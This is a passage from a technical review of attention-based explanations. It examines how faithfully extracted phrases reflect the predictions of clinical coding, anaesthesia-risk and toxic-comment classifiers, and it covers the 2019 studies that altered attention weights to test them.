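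Logistic regression's phrases are more likely to be faithful to its predictions than CAML's are. The model adds up one coefficient per word, so the total for a phrase is close to what those words contribute to the prediction. The physician still preferred CAML's phrases by a small margin.

Two of the published examples show that a physician's rating reveals little about a model. For an aneurysm of an abdominal artery, CAML and logistic regression picked the same passage, about a "right hepatic artery branch pseudoaneurysm", and the physician accepted it. He could not have told from the passage whether either model depended on it. For systolic heart failure, he marked the logistic regression's "pump systolic dysfunction" as highly informative and did not select CAML's passage, which was about a leaking heart valve. But valve disease often accompanies heart failure, so CAML may well have used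 that passage.

### Later checks on the same kind of attention

Li and colleagues ran two tests that the 2018 evaluation did not. They removed the attended words to see the effect on the predictions, and they compared those words with passages that medical professionals had marked in advance.

In the first test, they kept only the 200 tokens with the most attention, or 11 to 16% of the text. PLM-ICD's precision fell by 10% when it had to choose among the 50 most common codes and by 25% with the full set. CAML did worse than PLM-ICD on three of the four datasets. When they removed the most-attended tokens instead, LAAT's performance generally fell the most. PLM-ICD's fell less, and on the older datasets it fell even less than CAML's. Li and colleagues suggest that PLM-ICD's medical pre-training helps it find useful information in the remaining text. The tokens it attends to most are therefore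 nearly enough for its predictions, but it can often predict well without them. We can learn little about any single phrase from these results, because 200 tokens is many times the length of the phrases that the physician saw.

For the second test, the annotators marked 5,391 passages in 150 discharge summaries. Li and colleagues used F1 to score the agreement, with 100% meaning a perfect match.

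| Source of the evidence | Same passages | Same tokens |
|---|---|---|
| CAML | 0.1% | 3.1% |
| LAAT | 0.7% | 5.0% |
| PLM-ICD | 0.5% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2-Flash | 21.6% | 30.1% |

CAML scores 0.1% here, although a physician had accepted at least 46 of its 100 phrases. He judged a readable phrase in context, whereas this test compared the boundaries of passages with scattered, highly weighted tokens. Selecting 200 tokens probably lowered the scores too, as the annotators marked only about 13 tokens per code. With 50 tokens, and only the 50 most common codes, PLM-ICD's token score was 9.5%. Beckh and colleagues, who used an older set of annotations, report a high overlap between human evidence and the output of the best current systems. Plausibility scores evidently depend heavily on how researchers select and compare the words.

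Gemini 2-Flash, a general-purpose language model from Google, did much better, but Li and colleagues gave it the code and asked it to find supporting text. Like the 2018 description method, it finds plausible evidence regardless of how a coding model reached its prediction.

Some notes may contain no evidence for an assigned code. *From Documents to Spans* (2026) describes a program that searched a large collection of hospital notes for passages supporting their assigned codes and found none for 20.6% of the assignments. The program may have missed some passages, but CAML's method returns a phrase even when there is no evidence, because some position always has the largest weight.

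### Cancer reports and the effect of training data

*Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability of Clinical Text Classification Models?* (Metzner, Gao and colleagues, 2025) studied whether training data can bring attention closer to what specialists consider relevant. The classifier read pathology reports and predicted which of 69 body sites a cancer had started in. It was a transformer with two extra attention mechanisms on top, one over words and one over phrases. Specialists had highlighted the text that supported the correct site, usually because an earlier automatic system had got the site wrong, so the highlighted reports may be harder than average.

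They took 2,446 test reports with one highlight each and selected the words whose attention was above the 90th, 95th or 98th percentile for the report. They measured the share of the selected words that lay inside the highlight. The percentile limits how high this share can go. In a typical report of 550 words, the 90th percentile selects about 55 words, but an average highlight has 13, so the share would be about 24% even with ideal attention. The 98th percentile selects about 11 words, which could all fit inside the highlight.

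The overlap depended on the percentile and on the training data. Metzner and colleagues plotted the values for five training sets, which ranked as follows:

| Training data | Overlap, word attention | Overlap, phrase attention |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights only | lowest | lowest |
| Reports with the highlights deleted | medium | medium |
| Full reports | medium | medium |
| Full reports plus 96,679 more reports | high | medium |
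| Full reports plus 96,679 highlights | highest | highest |

Training on highlights alone gave the lowest overlap, probably because the model saw only text that specialists considered relevant and never had to learn to find it in a long report. Adding the highlights to full reports gave the highest overlap, but for word attention, adding the same number of ordinary reports worked about equally well. The extra reports also improved accuracy more, raising it from 90.0% to 90.8%, while the highlights raised it to 90.4%.

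So training can make a model's attention more plausible, meaning more like a specialist's, while barely changing the model's accuracy. The attention also overlapped more with the specialist's highlight when the prediction was correct, so a low overlap might be a useful warning of an error, but in practice nobody would have the highlight to compare with.

Another result from the same experiments suggests why overlap is poor evidence of faithfulness. The model trained on reports with the highlights deleted was 90.0% accurate on full reports, the same as the model trained on full reports, although it did slightly worse on rare cancers. The rest of a report evidently contains enough information to learn the task, so a classifier could put a lot of attention on the highlighted passage and still reach the same answer without it.

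Metzner and colleagues also found that comprehensiveness was lower for the specialists' highlights than in earlier research on non-clinical texts. This fits the idea that the highlights contain only part of the relevant information.

### Anaesthesia risk and a language model's output token

Before an operation, anaesthetists grade a patient's health on a scale that starts at class I for a healthy patient. In *Classifying American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status*, published in April 2026, Min-Chia Chen and colleagues adapted Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, to predict classes I to V from patients' records. The model classified 78.0% of the 4,899 test patients correctly. XGBoost, a much simpler method based on decision trees, classified 81.5% correctly.

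To see what the model focused on, they averaged the attention of all the heads in its last layer and ranked the input by the attention it received from the output token. They merged word pieces that had no space between them, so their "phrases" are mostly single words. For one patient in class III, the top 30 included "cirrhosis", "nonhealing", "diabetes" and "72-year-old". The lists they show for patients in classes II and IV were also mostly medical but included some administrative words.

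Chen and colleagues report no test of whether these words mattered to the prediction, such as deleting "cirrhosis" and running the model again, or comparing the top 30 words with 30 random ones. Two anaesthetists assessed the model's explanations for 40 patients and judged the reasoning clinically coherent in 91% of their ratings. But the model wrote those explanations as paragraphs in response to a separate prompt, so the ratings do not apply to the attention phrases.

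In another experiment, Chen and colleagues removed the anaesthesia plan, which included details such as the type of anaesthesia to be used, from the input records. This lowered accuracy from 78.0% to 73.4%. None of the high-attention words they name comes from the plan.

### What a clinician could wrongly conclude

The experiment with the anaesthesia plan shows that the model was getting some of its accuracy from a human judgement of the very thing it was supposed to predict, because an anaesthetist chooses the plan partly on the basis of how ill the patient seems. A hospital that wanted the risk class before anyone had made a plan should expect the lower accuracy measured without it. A clinician who sees "cirrhosis" and "diabetes" next to a prediction of class III will naturally overlook this and think that the model assessed the patient's illnesses as an anaesthetist would. Chen and colleagues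 draw the same conclusion at one point, writing that the attention results "confirm" a focus on such terms, "mirroring clinical reasoning", but elsewhere they advise treating the results as exploratory.

A sensible phrase can still accompany a wrong prediction. Cirrhosis and diabetes in a 72-year-old would also look like good reasons for class IV, meaning patients whose illness is a constant threat to life. The model put most class IV patients in class III. A doctor checking one of these errors would see real and serious illnesses and might not question the class.

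Single words can also mislead readers about the patient. "Cirrhosis" would look the same in the list whether the note said that the patient had it, that a scan had ruled it out, or that the patient's father had it.

Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about judging explanations by how well users perform applies here too. In *Automatic ICD-10 Coding and Training System*, the median F1 score of eight coders rose from 0.832 to 0.922 when they used the system's predicted codes, but the experiment did not test the highlights. A trainee who uses the highlights to learn which words justify a code may instead be learning which words the classifier relies on, or even words it does not use.

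A phrase can still help a clinician check a code. If the note mentions a pseudoaneurysm of the hepatic artery, that supports the aneurysm code no matter how the model arrived at it. But phrases only help check codes the model assigned. If the model missed a diagnosis, the clinician gets no phrase for it, and convincing phrases for the other codes could make the list of codes look complete.

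## Toxic comments in which people marked the offending phrases

Online comments allow a much larger comparison between attention and human marks than the 150 discharge summaries that annotators had marked. In 2021, 91 teams competed to find the toxic phrases in the same 2,000 comments, so that moderators could quickly see why a program had flagged a comment. A few teams found the phrases by using the attention weights of a classifier trained without any marked phrases.

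### The comments and their marks

The competition was part of SemEval, an annual series of contests in language processing. *SemEval-2021 Task 5* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2021) describes the data. The comments came from Civil Comments, a start-up that ran a commenting system for online publications until 2017. Earlier raters had judged about 30,000 of them toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people want to leave the conversation. For 10,629 of these, the organisers asked up to seven new raters per comment to highlight the words that made it toxic. Raters could instead tick a box if they thought that the whole comment was toxic or that none of it was.

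The organisers counted a character as toxic if most of the comment's raters had highlighted it. If raters highlighted different phrases, this rule can leave a comment with no marked phrase, as happened with "Fits the despicable piece of trash like a glove". Agreement between raters was moderate. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.61 for a first sample of 35 comments and stayed above 0.55 for larger ones.

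Most of the marked phrases are single words. "Stupid" and "idiot" occur hundreds of times, so a method that finds only single-word insults can do well.

### Scoring by character

The competition scored each comment by comparing the set $S$ of characters that a system returned with the set $G$ of characters that the raters had marked:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|S \cap G|}{|S| + |G|}.$$

The final score is the average over all comments. Suppose the raters marked "piece of crap", which has 13 characters including the spaces.

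| Extracted | Characters in common | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| "piece of crap" | 13 | 1.00 |
| "piece" and "crap" | 9 | 0.82 |
| "crap" | 4 | 0.47 |

Because of this partial credit, a system can have a respectable average and still find few long phrases completely.

If people marked no phrase in a comment, a system scores 1 for returning nothing and 0 for returning anything. *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* (Schouten, Barbarestani and colleagues, 2023) reports that 19.7% of the comments in the test set are of this kind. A system that never returned anything would therefore score 0.197, which is higher than the organisers' random baseline of 0.122.

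### Attention from a whole-comment classifier

*UTNLP at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (Salemi, Sabri and colleagues, 2021) describes the University of Tehran's entry. The team reasoned that a classifier trained to recognise toxic comments should learn to attend to the toxic words. They built one from BERT, with an attention layer and two further layers on top, and trained it on 289,298 comments that had only a label for the whole comment. It classified 85% of comments correctly. They left BERT's own weights unchanged because adjusting them made the extracted phrases worse, so they chose the design partly for how well its attention matched human marks.

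If the classifier called a comment non-toxic, the system returned nothing. Otherwise it averaged the attention on each word's pieces, kept words in the top 75% of attention scores with a weight of at least 0.0001, and removed stop words. Salemi and colleagues chose the two cut-offs by trying many combinations and comparing F1 scores, so the method needed some marked phrases even though the classifier did not train on them.

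| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Random words | 0.17 |
| List of 1,616 hate words | 0.332 |
| Words with negative sentiment | 0.378 |
| Hate words and negative words together | 0.418 |
| Attention with cut-offs, stop words removed | 0.609 |
| Best system trained on marked phrases | 0.684 |

The best system combined three models trained to label each word as toxic or not, and returned only the characters that all three marked as toxic. Extracting phrases from attention weights achieved most of that system's performance without training on word-level labels.

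The method found 78% of the single-word phrases, but only 16% of the multi-word phrases in full. Salemi and colleagues explain that attention concentrated on one word and left little for the others. The cut-off of 0.0001 fits this explanation. With even attention, each word in a comment of average length (35 words) would get about 0.029, nearly 300 times the cut-off. The rule could only have singled out a word or two if most of the others received almost no attention. The cumulative rule would not have helped, because if one word has 90% of the attention, the shortest run that reaches 60% is that word alone.

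Removing stop words also breaks up phrases. "Piece of crap" can only come out as "piece" and "crap", however much attention "of" receives, and "man is he stupid" loses "is he". The filter, rather than the attention weights, may therefore explain some of the 84% of multi-word phrases that the system did not find in full. Salemi and colleagues do not report how many phrases contain a stop word, so the size of this effect is unknown. The filter presumably still raised the average score, since most marked phrases are single-word insults.

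More elaborate rules scored lower than the original rule, which had an F1 of 0.601 on the team's own test. Adding every word on the hate list to the original rule's output lowered F1 to 0.496. F1 fell to 0.354 when a small neural network chose the words based on their attention, part of speech, sentiment and whether they were on the hate list.

Salemi and colleagues also report an F1 of 0.808 when they gave the system each comment's true label instead of the classifier's prediction. This score can't be fairly compared with the competition winner's 0.708. Raters had already judged every comment in the task toxic, so the "true label" presumably indicated whether a comment had a marked phrase. That information alone would guarantee a perfect score on the fifth of test comments that had none.

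### Attention compared with training on the marks

Other teams had less success with attention. Two that used LSTM classifiers scored 0.497 and 0.501. In the organisers' table of methods that did not train on marked phrases, SHAP applied to a BERT classifier scored highest, at 0.599. SHAP estimates a word's effect by averaging over many combinations of the other words. The organisers concluded that general-purpose methods had done better than attention, but their table leaves out the Tehran team's 0.609, which would have come first.

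Pavlopoulos, Laugier and colleagues (2022), in *From the Detection of Toxic Spans in Online Discussions to the Analysis*, made a more controlled comparison. They had three experienced raters mark the offending phrases in each of 11,006 comments from the same source. They compared models trained to label words with classifiers trained on whole comments. For the classifiers, they selected the words whose attention exceeded a threshold, which they tuned on a separate set of marked comments.

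| Method | Trained on | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SpanBERT, labelling words | marked phrases | 63.0 |
| BERT, labelling words | marked phrases | 59.7 |
| LSTM, labelling words | marked phrases | 58.9 |
| LSTM classifier, attention | whole-comment labels | 57.7 |
| BERT classifier, attention | whole-comment labels | 49.1 |
| Any word seen in a marked phrase | marked phrases | 41.0 |
| Random words | nothing | 7.3 |

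The LSTM's attention scored within about a point of the LSTM trained on marked phrases. When the classifier was trained on 80,000 more comments, its attention scored 58.8, nearly matching the LSTM trained on marked phrases. Marking phrases costs about three times as much as labelling whole comments, so attention could be a cheaper way to find toxic phrases.

The scores are less impressive than they look because about 5,000 of the 11,006 comments have no marked phrase. A program that always returned nothing would score about 45%, and BERT's attention scores only 49.1%.

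BERT's attention matched the human marks less well than the LSTM's, even though BERT was the better classifier. Given one toxic and one non-toxic comment, BERT ranked the toxic one higher 96.1% of the time, compared with 90.9% for the LSTM. Pavlopoulos and colleagues averaged the attention of all the heads in BERT's last layer. Brunner and colleagues found that by that stage a hidden vector is mostly a blend of other tokens, so we should expect a poor match even if the classifier relied on exactly the words that people marked.

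### Comments from other websites

Schouten and colleagues tested how well the methods work on comments from a new source. Besides the SemEval comments, they used HateXplain, a set of Twitter and Gab posts in which annotators highlighted the words that justified their labels. They applied four attribution methods to a BERT classifier but did not test attention. They rescaled the scores to sum to 1 and kept the words above a threshold, much as one would with attention weights.

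The table gives the F1 score, in per cent, of the best method of each kind on toxic comments.

| Method | SemEval, trained on SemEval | SemEval, trained on HateXplain | HateXplain, trained on HateXplain | HateXplain, trained on SemEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT trained on marked phrases | 64.4 | 27.5 | 74.9 | 42.8 |
| Word list built from marked phrases | 59.8 | 13.6 | 64.7 | 24.6 |
| Attribution method | 57.6 | 35.0 | 54.0 | 39.0 |
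| Ready-made word list | 46.1 | 46.1 | 47.4 | 47.4 |

BERT scored far higher than the other methods on familiar data, but a ready-made list of abusive words scored highest on unfamiliar data. The word list built from HateXplain scored lower on the SemEval comments than the 19.7% a program could get by returning nothing. The attribution methods kept an average of 62% of their original score on unfamiliar data, compared with 50% for BERT.

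Schouten and colleagues examined 450 errors by hand. The attribution methods missed an explicitly toxic word in about 37% of their errors on each dataset, while the word lists missed one in 20% of theirs on HateXplain and 2% on SemEval. The word lists made other mistakes, such as finding "lame" inside "blame".

On the SemEval comments, 71% of the attribution method's wrong answers were blank. One reason may be that a threshold tuned on short posts was too strict for longer comments, which can also happen with attention.

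### A selector under the name of attention

Arshad, Saleem and Hussain (2026), in *MUTEX*, extended the task to Urdu. Their dataset contains 14,342 texts from social media, news sites and YouTube, with the toxic phrases marked word by word. Their main system, a multilingual transformer trained on these marks, reached a token-level F1 of 60.0%. "Attention-based rationale extraction", which needs only whole-text labels, reached 53.8%.

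Pavlopoulos and colleagues used the same name for attention with a threshold, but the method in *MUTEX* works differently. One network selects tokens, and a second predicts toxicity from the selected tokens alone. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}} + \lambda\,|R|,$$

where $|R|$ is the number of selected tokens and $\lambda$ sets the price of each one. The first network therefore learns to choose a small set of tokens that is enough for the second. This is a trained selector, so the 53.8% is not evidence about phrases extracted from attention weights.

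A third entry in the comparison, "attention analysis", scored 52.7%. Arshad and colleagues describe averaging the attention that each token receives in the last layer and treating tokens with an average above 0.3 as possible signs of toxicity. Since these averages sum to 1, at most three tokens in a text can exceed 0.3, but the phrases people marked have 7.5 tokens on average.

The description also does not make clear which model the attention came from. Arshad and colleagues say they examined their main system, which was trained on marked phrases, but they list the method as needing only whole-text labels. They also give the average text length as 7 to 9 tokens in one place and 102 in another. Given these inconsistencies, the small gap between 52.7% and 53.8% is not worth interpreting.

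### Looking for cliffs in Chinese text

Most Chinese language models treat each character as a token, and an insult usually takes several characters, so keeping only the highest-scoring tokens tends to leave fragments of words. *ToxiTrace* (Li, Shou and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a rule that detects sudden rises and falls in the scores.

Their scores come from gradients, not attention. If $e_i$ is the embedding of token $i$ and $P$ is the probability of the predicted class, the score is

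$$s_i = \left\| e_i \odot \frac{\partial \log P}{\partial e_i} \right\|_2,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. This is a gradient score in which larger entries in the embedding count for more.

The extraction rule first calculates the mean score in the text and the median size of the jump between neighbouring tokens. It then works as follows:

1. Scan from left to right, and start a phrase at a token that scores above the mean and exceeds the previous token by more than the median jump.
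2. End the phrase at the edge of a cliff, where the score falls by more than the median jump and the next fall is no larger than that.
3. If there is no such edge before the scores drop to the mean or below, end the phrase at the last token above the mean.
4. Repeat the scan from right to left and merge the overlapping results.

Suppose eight characters score 1, 2, 9, 8, 7, 2, 1 and 2. The mean is 4 and the median jump is 1. The phrase starts at the 9 and ends at the 7, after which the score drops by 5. The second scan runs from right to left and is for phrases whose scores climb gradually from left to right, since they may start with a sudden rise when read in reverse.

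The rule sometimes splits phrases. On the attention weights for "The plot was not at all convincing to me", it would return "not" and "convincing" separately because "at all" has lower weights than the words on either side. The rule works better for insults in which every character scores highly than for negations with low-scoring words in the middle.

Li, Shou and colleagues tested it on 2,533 Chinese texts with marked phrases. The classifiers in the first three rows of the table were trained only on whole-text labels.

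| Method | Character F1 (%) |
|---|---|
| High-attention tokens | 33.17 |
| Top 15% of tokens by gradient score | 43.02 |
| Contiguous phrases by the cliff rule | 55.20 |
| Cliff rule after ToxiTrace training | 77.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, asked to find the phrases | 79.67 |

The attention figure probably also uses the top 15% of tokens, in which case the ten-point gap between the first two rows comes from the scores themselves. The rise from 43.02% to 55.20% comes with the same kind of score and a different extraction rule. As with the clinical notes, the match with human marks depends heavily on that rule. But the cliff rule can also vary how much text it returns. In the example with eight characters, the top 15% is a single character, so some of the gain may come from flexible length and not from keeping neighbours together.

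The largest improvement came from further training. Li, Shou and colleagues gave Gemini the phrases found by the cliff rule as hints and asked it to mark the toxic phrases correctly. They then trained the classifier to have larger gradients on the marked tokens than on the others. The full method had an F1 of 77.9% when a phrase counted as correct if it overlapped a human mark by more than half. The F1 fell to 72.0% without Gemini's corrections. Without the training on gradients, it fell to 65.2%, about the same as before the further training.

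Li, Shou and colleagues also tested whether the classifier depended on the extracted phrases, using another Chinese dataset. Masking the phrases lowered the predicted probability of toxicity, and lowered it more after the new training than before. Masking the same number of random tokens raised the average probability slightly, from 0.887 to 0.902. This is evidence of faithfulness only for the gradient-based phrases, because they did not run the same test on the high-attention tokens.

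### Training attention to match human marks

If people have already marked the toxic words, a developer can also train attention to land on them. Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, did this with BERT and the HateXplain posts, which it had to classify as normal, offensive or hate speech. They used one attention head in the eighth layer and looked at its attention from the special token that BERT uses for classification. For posts labelled offensive or hateful, they added a penalty to the usual training loss:

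$$\ell = \ell_{\text{class}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\left(\frac{a_i}{\sum_j a_j} - r_i\right)^2 .$$

Here $a_i$ is the attention on token $i$, $L$ is the number of tokens, and $r_i$ is 1 if at least half of the annotators who highlighted anything included that token, and 0 otherwise. In the main experiments, $\lambda$ is 10.

Attention shares sum to 1, so when several tokens are marked, their shares cannot all reach the target of 1. The penalty is smallest when the marked tokens share the attention equally, for example 0.25 each for a four-token phrase. This counters the tendency for one word to take nearly all the attention, which spoiled the Tehran team's longer phrases.

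The phrase score for plausibility counts a match when the text that both the model and the annotators marked is more than half of the text that either marked.

| Plausibility | Ordinary BERT attention | Trained attention |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase F1 | 0.130 | 0.539 |
| Token F1 | 0.497 | 0.651 |

The faithfulness scores changed much less.

| Faithfulness | Ordinary BERT attention | Trained attention |
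|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.447 | 0.417 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.057 | −0.013 |

The phrase score quadrupled, comprehensiveness fell slightly and sufficiency improved slightly. Accuracy hardly changed (0.690 and 0.696). Only one of the two measures supports Eilertsen and colleagues' description of the new explanations as more faithful. On a Portuguese dataset, removing the highlighted tokens had much less effect than removing the tokens LIME highlighted for an ordinary classifier of the same type (comprehensiveness of 0.454 against 0.909).

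Some of the gain in plausibility may also come from where the cut-off falls. Without a cut-off, the trained attention was slightly worse than ordinary BERT at ranking marked tokens above unmarked ones (0.753 against 0.778). With a cut-off, 94% of the tokens it highlighted were ones people had marked, but it missed about two in five marked tokens.

Faithfulness may not have risen along with plausibility because the penalty acts on just one of BERT's 144 heads. The model can satisfy it by making that head attend to the marked words while the other heads stay as they were. Eilertsen and colleagues found that applying the penalty to any head in layers 6 to 11 gave similar results, with little change in the classifications. They take this as a sign of robustness. It also suggests that a head can learn to match the annotators' markings without much influence on the classification.

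### Toxic words and the words a classifier used

The raters in all these datasets marked the words that make a comment toxic, which are often but not always the words a classifier uses. A method can also match human judgement without consulting a classifier, as with the code descriptions for clinical notes. The winning team in the SemEval competition built a word list from the marked phrases in the training data, and looking up words in that list was enough to score 0.650, better than any of the attention methods.

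Eilertsen and colleagues give an example in which a reclaimed slur in a friendly remark received 99% of the head's attention, but the model correctly classified the remark as normal. The slur would make no sense as the reason for that prediction. The head may have learned to attend to words that annotators tend to mark, regardless of the post's label.

As in the anaesthesia records, a model can pick out the right phrase and still assign the wrong label. In a post comparing refugees to rabid foxes, the trained attention focused on the words of the comparison, which the annotators had also marked. The model classified the post as offensive instead of hate speech, although it gave hate speech a probability of 39%, up from 7% without the penalty.

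A poor match, on the other hand, may be due to errors in the human marks. Schouten and colleagues considered the marks doubtful in 23.5% of the SemEval errors they examined and 40.9% of the HateXplain errors. Salemi and colleagues show a comment where the marked phrase is "r one th", from the middle of "for one thing", so the character positions must have shifted. This may have happened in their own processing, since the comments they print have lost their punctuation and the word "a".

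Annotators may also follow different conventions. Schouten and colleagues count it as an error when a method includes the group under attack in the toxic phrase. Li, Shou and colleagues give "Henan people" as an example of a correct toxic phrase, and their instructions to Gemini include similar phrases. An extracted group name would therefore count as an error in one study and as correct in the other, even if the classifier had used the name in the same way.

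The raters' marks are least useful when the classifier has learned something it should not have. Hate speech classifiers are often oversensitive to words for ethnic or religious groups. Suppose a classifier flags "My Muslim neighbour is an idiot" mainly because of "Muslim", while the raters marked "idiot". A faithful method would return "Muslim" and score zero, while a method that always returned the insult would get a perfect score. A developer would need the answer "Muslim" to discover the bias. Replacing each word in turn, as suggested for "boston" in the business news, would show which answer is faithful.

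## Experiments that alter a classifier's attention and watch the prediction

Researchers can test a phrase by changing the text, such as by swapping "Muslim" for another word, or they can leave the text alone and change the attention. In the second kind of test, the classifier computes its hidden states as usual, the researcher replaces the attention weights, and the output layer makes a prediction from the new weighted average. If the decision depends on attending to a phrase, moving the attention elsewhere should change the prediction.

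Three teams ran experiments of this kind in 2019 and disagreed about how to interpret them. Most of their classifiers were recurrent networks, which transformers have since largely replaced, so their numbers are out of date, but researchers still argue about attention in much the same terms.

### Attention and the effect of deleting one word

Jain and Wallace first compared word rankings without altering the attention weights. They trained bidirectional LSTMs on seven two-class datasets of film reviews, tweets about drug side effects, newsgroup posts, news articles and hospital notes. They then ranked the words in each test text by attention, by gradient and by leave-one-out, which deletes one word at a time and records how much the output changes.

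The average Kendall's tau correlation between attention and leave-one-out was between 0.05 and 0.44, depending on the dataset and the class. At 0.44, the two methods rank a random pair of words in the same order 72% of the time. At 0.05, they do so 52.5% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance.

Some of this disagreement may come from the many neutral words in a long review, such as "the" and "of", whose relative ranking doesn't matter. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this, but gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other much better than either agreed with attention, and neutral words should have lowered that agreement just as much. They also allow that attention might still agree with the other measures about the few most important words. Phrase extraction depends mainly on those few, so a low correlation over a whole text is stronger evidence against a shaded heatmap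 than against a short phrase.

### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times, kept the hidden states fixed, and recorded the median change in the output. For many texts the change was small, even though one word had received a lot of attention before the shuffle. In one negative film review, the heaviest weight was on "waste", from "what a waste of time", and the classifier's output was 0.01, close to the minimum of 0. Shuffling the weights changed this output by a median of only 0.006.

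They also searched for the most different weights that would leave the prediction alone. For a single alternative set of weights $\tilde\alpha$, the search amounts to

$$\max_{\tilde\alpha}\ \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde\alpha, \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\hat y(\tilde\alpha) - \hat y(\alpha)| \le 0.01 .$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two distributions are. It is 0 if they are identical and reaches its maximum of about 0.69 if no word gets weight in both. For many texts, the search found weights whose JSD from the original weights was close to this maximum. In the film review, it moved the attention from "waste" to "was", and the output stayed at 0.01. An extraction rule would have returned a few words around "waste" from the original weights and a few words around "was" from the new ones.

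The earlier formula helps explain this, because it makes the prediction a weighted average of the scores at each position. Suppose the hidden states of a four-word text score 3.0, 2.8, 3.1 and 2.9. Whatever the weights are, the average lies between 2.8 and 3.1, and the probability lies between 0.943 and 0.957. Tutek and Šnajder's single-position tests suggest that texts with such similar scores across positions are common with recurrent classifiers.

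Hospital notes from patients with diabetes were an exception. Shuffling the weights changed those predictions a lot, and the search could not find weights far from the originals. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in these notes are very reliable signs of diabetes, so the classifier has to attend to them. Attention was much easier to rearrange in notes from patients without diabetes, where the label depends on the absence of such words. A phrase extracted for a "no diabetes" prediction should therefore be trusted less than one for "diabetes", even when both come from the same classifier.

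### Removing the most attended items

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested whether attention weights reflect the importance of the hidden states. They did not test whether those states still represent the original words, which made the test easier to pass. They set some weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed.

They used four datasets, each with five or ten classes: questions from Yahoo Answers sorted by topic, and reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp sorted by rating. Some of their classifiers had a single layer of attention over all the words. Others were hierarchical, with one layer over the words of each sentence and another over the sentences. Each kind came in three versions: one with a recurrent network before the attention, one with a convolution that mixed in only the two nearest words or sentences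 on each side, and one with no mixing.

In the hierarchical recurrent classifiers, removing the most attended sentence changed the decision in only 9 to 14% of texts, although most texts had ten sentences or fewer. Still, removing that sentence changed the decision more often than removing a randomly chosen one. In 8 to 12% of texts, the decision changed when the most attended sentence was removed but not when the random one was, and the reverse happened in 1 to 3%.

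Redundancy explains part of this, as with the review that contained "dreadful" twice. Serrano and Smith therefore removed items one after another until the decision changed, and compared four orderings: random, by attention, by gradient, and by attention multiplied by gradient. The gradient measures how much a small change in each attention weight changes the output.

Removing items in order of attention usually changed the prediction with fewer removals than random order, but with more than ordering by gradient. In every classifier with a recurrent network or a convolution, the texts where gradients needed fewer removals outnumbered those where attention did by at least 1.6 to 1. Ranking items by the product of attention and gradient often needed slightly fewer removals still. Redundancy in the texts can't explain these differences, because every ordering was tested on the same texts. Smaller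 sets of items could change the prediction, but attention did not rank them at the top.

The formula for a two-class classifier shows why gradients help. The gradient of the logit (the prediction before it is converted to a probability) with respect to $\alpha_t$ is the score at position $t$, so attention times gradient is that position's contribution to the logit.

The version of the classifier mattered as much as the order of removing weights. With a recurrent network and attention over all the words, the decision often changed only after removing a large fraction of the weights. It changed much sooner with a convolution, and sooner still when the classifier didn't combine information across words before applying attention. In this last version, attention was about as good as gradients, or better, for choosing which weights to remove first. Random removal also changed decisions faster in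 this version, so some of the speed came from decisions that were easier to change.

Serrano and Smith report in their appendix how much of the original attention had been removed by the time the decision changed, which bears directly on the cumulative rule. The share was often high when they removed items by attention. It was typically lower by about 0.25 or more when they removed items by gradient or by the product. A phrase can therefore hold most of a text's attention without being needed for the decision, while removing items with a smaller total can be enough to change it.

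### Whether the classifier needs attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied to Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found the correlations convincing and objected mainly to the shuffling and the search. They argued that one should check whether a task needs attention at all before asking whether attention explains the classifier. To check this, they retrained Jain and Wallace's LSTMs with every attention weight fixed at $1/n$.

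| Dataset | F1 with learned attention | F1 with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes notes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anaemia notes | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| Long film reviews (IMDb) | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| Film-review sentences (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| News articles (AG News) | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| Newsgroup posts | 0.942 | 0.934 |

Learned attention barely helped on the last three datasets. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the two news datasets cannot settle the dispute, since there is no point in using attention to explain a classifier that it doesn't improve. This argument defends attention in general but gives less reason to trust many of the phrases extracted from it. For example, a phrase extracted from the AG News classifier comes from learned attention that adds only 0.004 to the classifier's F1 score.

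However, a classifier trained with equal weights is different from one trained with learned attention, which may have come to depend on that attention even if the task does not require it. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) tests both cases. Training and testing single-text classifiers with equal weights lowered accuracy by about 0.5 points on average, whereas shuffling the learned weights of trained classifiers lowered it by about 4.2. On some other kinds of task, shuffling lowered performance by 12 to 30 points. Disturbing attention had the least effect in single-text classification, which is where people extract phrases to explain a label.

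To judge how different two sets of weights must be for the difference to matter, Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained the same LSTM eight times from different random starting points. The eight classifiers distributed their attention similarly on SST, but their distributions varied widely on the notes from patients without diabetes, even with no adversary involved. This makes the search's success on those notes less impressive.

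If retraining a classifier changes the extracted phrase but not the label, the phrase may reflect an accident of training. It could still be faithful to the classifier it came from, because two classifiers may reach the same label from different evidence. But it would be misleading to present the phrase as the cue that the model learns for that class in every training run.

### Reusing the weights in a simpler classifier

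Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether attention picks out useful words by imposing the trained LSTM's weights on a much simpler classifier, which processes each word separately. They compared these weights with equal weights and with weights that the simple classifier learned itself.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also devised a fairer way to find alternative weights than Jain and Wallace's search, which had handled each text separately and ignored the layer that normally computes the weights. They trained a second LSTM to imitate the first one's predictions while attending as differently as possible, and a single setting controlled the balance between these two aims. The last row of the table shows how useful the second LSTM's weights were to the simple classifier.

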